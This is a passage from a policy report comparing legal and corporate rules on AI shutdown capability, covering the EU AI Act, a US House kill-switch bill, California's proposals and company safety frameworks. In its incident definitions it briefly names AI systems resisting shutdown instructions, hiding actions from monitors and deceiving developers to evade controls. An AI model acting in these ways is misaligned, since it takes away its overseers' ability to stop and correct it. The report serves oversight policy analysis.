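| Recording bypasses | No express duty | No | Not in the state's summary |
| Keeping documents current | Yes | No | Shutdown protocols required, but no updating rule in the summary |
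| Reviewing changes | Only "substantial" ones | No | Independent testing would continue after release |
| Outside check | For some systems | Only after a shutdown order | Yes, by licensed auditors |

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build it so that its overseers can bring it to a halt in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for systems like these, so the current text may give a different date.

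Other articles deal with upkeep indirectly. The provider must keep its technical documentation up to date. Its instructions for use must describe the means of human oversight and any maintenance the system needs, including how often. A provider could therefore tell customers to press the stop button once a month and check that the system halts, and customers would have to do so. But the provider decides what maintenance is necessary, and a provider that never considered that the stop button might stop working would leave the test out.

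Perez identifies a related weakness in the Act. A company using a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, but the Act gives the company no independent way to find risks that the instructions overlook.

A substantial modification requires a fresh assessment of whether the system complies. Smaller changes do not, although renaming one account could be enough to break a stop path. If another company makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes on responsibility for the stop button, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. Perez points out that the original developer then owes the new provider cooperation, information and "reasonably expected technical access". But the Act directs these duties at assessing compliance, not at stopping the system, so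 responsibility for the stop button can pass to the company less able to carry it out.

Public authorities can order a system off the market, but none has power over its off-switch. The Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, a company that suspends or corrects a system must notify specified parties, but no one has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

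### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Congress has not passed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. It would apply to companies that offer such a system through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions.

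In the bill, "maintain" might mean keeping the switch in working order, which would imply testing it, or just continuing to have one. The bill does not mention tests of the switch, records of bypasses, documentation or reviews of changes. Within 180 days, the department would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could recommend regular tests. The government would check a company's switch only after ordering a shutdown and hearing from the company that it had obeyed, so the first outside check would come during an emergency.

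Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Reportable incidents include an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These all concern the behaviour of the AI, and the list does not include a stop command that an engineer broke by accident. The definition also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so a company that found a broken off-switch in a drill would not have to report it.

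The bill also exempts technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This lets a company test its switch without risking a fine of up to $2 million a day for a fault it finds and fixes in time. But a company that never tested could have a broken switch for three years, repair it within 30 days of finding out, and pay nothing. Read literally, the exemption could even cover a switch that failed when the government ordered a halt, for which the fine could otherwise reach $20 million a day.

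A small change would make the exemption encourage testing. For example, it could apply only to companies that had tested the switch successfully in the previous three months. (This is a suggestion based on the bill's wording, not part of any proposal.)

### California's second attempt

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI bill SB 1047. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have required developers of the most advanced models to have shutdown capabilities, state in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and submit their risk assessments and safeguards to outside audit.

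Two years later, on 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order set up a group of experts to advise the state, and one of its tasks was to explore how companies and the state could make sure that someone could shut down a dangerous model. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names the group's four members.

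California published its recommendations on 18 November. The governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for "verified" shutdown protocols for models, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, and that the state would use its authority if a company refused to act.

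A duty to demonstrate a shutdown is stronger than a duty to maintain the capability, because a company can't demonstrate a switch that doesn't work. But a demonstration soon goes out of date. The company in the earlier example makes 50 releases a week, and one in a thousand breaks the stop path. If it demonstrated its switch once and never tested it again, there would be about a 93% chance that the switch would no longer work after a year. The rule's value would depend on how often companies had to repeat the demonstration, which the state's summary does not specify.

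The proposals on auditors are more detailed. California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they keep getting work. Such an auditor might hesitate to ask for a live shutdown that interrupts customers. The earlier failures at BP and in the North Sea suggest that auditors should also be required to watch the switch work, not just read the procedure for it.

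None of the shutdown recommendations is law. Legislators can propose bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that AVERI, a nonprofit focused on auditing AI developers, wants Governor Newsom to call a special session or act under his existing powers.

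California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Neither gives the state power to interrupt the model or specifies what officials should do with a report. California's recommendations would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. If legislators rewrite the list of reportable incidents, they could add off-switches that fail a test. Regulators might then learn how often off-switches fail tests, as Norwegian regulators do for valves.

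### Forty instruments, seven binding

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU's law, the older Korean law and Vietnam's provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other four provide for suspending a service, ending a licence or ordering a company to stop breaking the rules. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. As of July 2026, countries including Britain, Canada and Australia had no binding AI statute.

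Under the older Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but the government can only recommend that companies install one. A company could therefore be legally required to use a switch that it never had to build or test. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, mentions the emergency shutdown only to fund research into how it might work.

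Perez judges that Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities most completely. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

Perez studied how people order and carry out a stop, not upkeep, but the omissions he found matter for upkeep too. No instrument in force covers the servers an AI system runs on, the chips or the power supply, so no AI law requires anyone to test a halt at those levels. None provides for halting a system at several points at once or sets the order for doing so. The EU Act requires a "safe state" without defining one, so a tester can't be sure what would count as a pass. No instrument specifies who may restart a system or on what evidence.

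He recommends that everyone whose cooperation a halt requires should be bound by a plan agreed before deployment. Such a plan would also make a joint test possible. At present, a developer, a cloud company and the business using an agent could each test their own controls successfully without finding out whether the controls work together. (The point about testing is an inference from his analysis.)

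### What the companies have promised

The published safety frameworks of the three leading American developers are mainly about whether to develop or release a model. Perez reviewed the versions current in October 2026:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, commits the company to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios, which depend on what its competitors are doing.
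- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, responds to an unacceptable risk by withholding deployment.
- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk category, until it has specified good enough safeguards.

None of these company rules commits the company to being able to halt a model that is already running, so none requires it to test such a halt, record exemptions from it or let an outsider check it. Google DeepMind's rules come closest to accounting for bypasses. When the company estimates the remaining risk, it includes the likelihood that someone or something will have "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" its safeguards.

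A developer may do more in practice than its public framework requires. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers in June 2026, although its policy did not provide for halting a running model. Any of the three developers could also have a thorough internal programme of shutdown tests. But unless a company publishes a commitment to run such tests, outsiders can't ask whether it has kept that commitment, and it can drop the tests without telling anyone.

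Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 goes further by requiring developers to describe how they would return to an earlier version of a system or turn off individual features, and how long either change would take to reach every place the system runs. If developers measured this time regularly, an increase would be a useful warning of degradation, as it is when a shutdown valve closes more slowly each year. But the standard requires only a description, which a developer could write from the design without measuring anything.

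In September 2026 the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends four layers of control, one of which is an independent outside auditor. The Accord is voluntary and does not mention halting an AI system, but the auditors could check off-switches if the companies let them.

### The dispute over mandated switches

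eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly criticised the 2024 California bill as a threat to innovation with "technically infeasible requirements". The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos has since weakened the complaint about feasibility for models that developers run as a service.

The objection remains strong for open weights, because nobody can switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Supporters have mostly responded by limiting what the law covers. The 2024 bill applied only to versions of a model under the developer's control. The House bill would probably not cover a company that published its weights without hosting the model. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) argues for passing it quickly because, he says, models whose weights are not public are already hacking other companies. That is a reasonable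 defence of the bill as a response to the incidents of 2026, but the bill would still leave open models without an off-switch.

Another objection is that a government able to shut down an AI service might do so for political reasons or to punish a company it dislikes. When the US government acted against Fable and Mythos without disclosing a specific security finding, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Supporters of a shutdown law can respond that the government stopped a model without any law written for the purpose, so a law could limit a power the government already uses.

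The House bill does limit the Secretary's power. The Secretary could act only after one of the listed incidents, the response would have to be proportionate, and Congress would receive a report. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the department would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, and the request would fail if the department did not answer. A service could therefore be off for a week before the company learned the outcome. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Perez criticises the bill for setting no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. He would have each order expire after a short period unless the government showed again that it was necessary. He would also let the government act on an imminent danger, which would make the power more useful in an emergency but easier to abuse.

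Some researchers have proposed hardware leases, under which chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator regularly renews their permission. Many failures of the switch would be noticed immediately because the chips would stop. But whoever granted the renewals could stop every customer's chips by not renewing permission.

Opponents also argue that a mandatory switch would attract attackers, since anyone who could operate it could shut down a service that millions of people use. Perez warns that when more parties have authority to order a stop, an impostor has more people to impersonate. He recommends checking who sent the order and whether they have authority for that particular stop, using controls that the AI agent can't reach. The House bill reduces the danger by having the government send an order to the company instead of operating a switch itself, so an attacker with a forged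 order would still have to convince the company's staff.

These checks need upkeep as well. The key that authenticates a government order can expire, and a list of officials who may send one will be out of date after the next change of administration. A company with a working stop command might still lose an hour at night trying to find out whether an order is genuine, though this is an inference from the industrial cases. A drill could cover these checks if an official sent a test order without warning and the company timed how long the last of a chosen group of agents took to stop.
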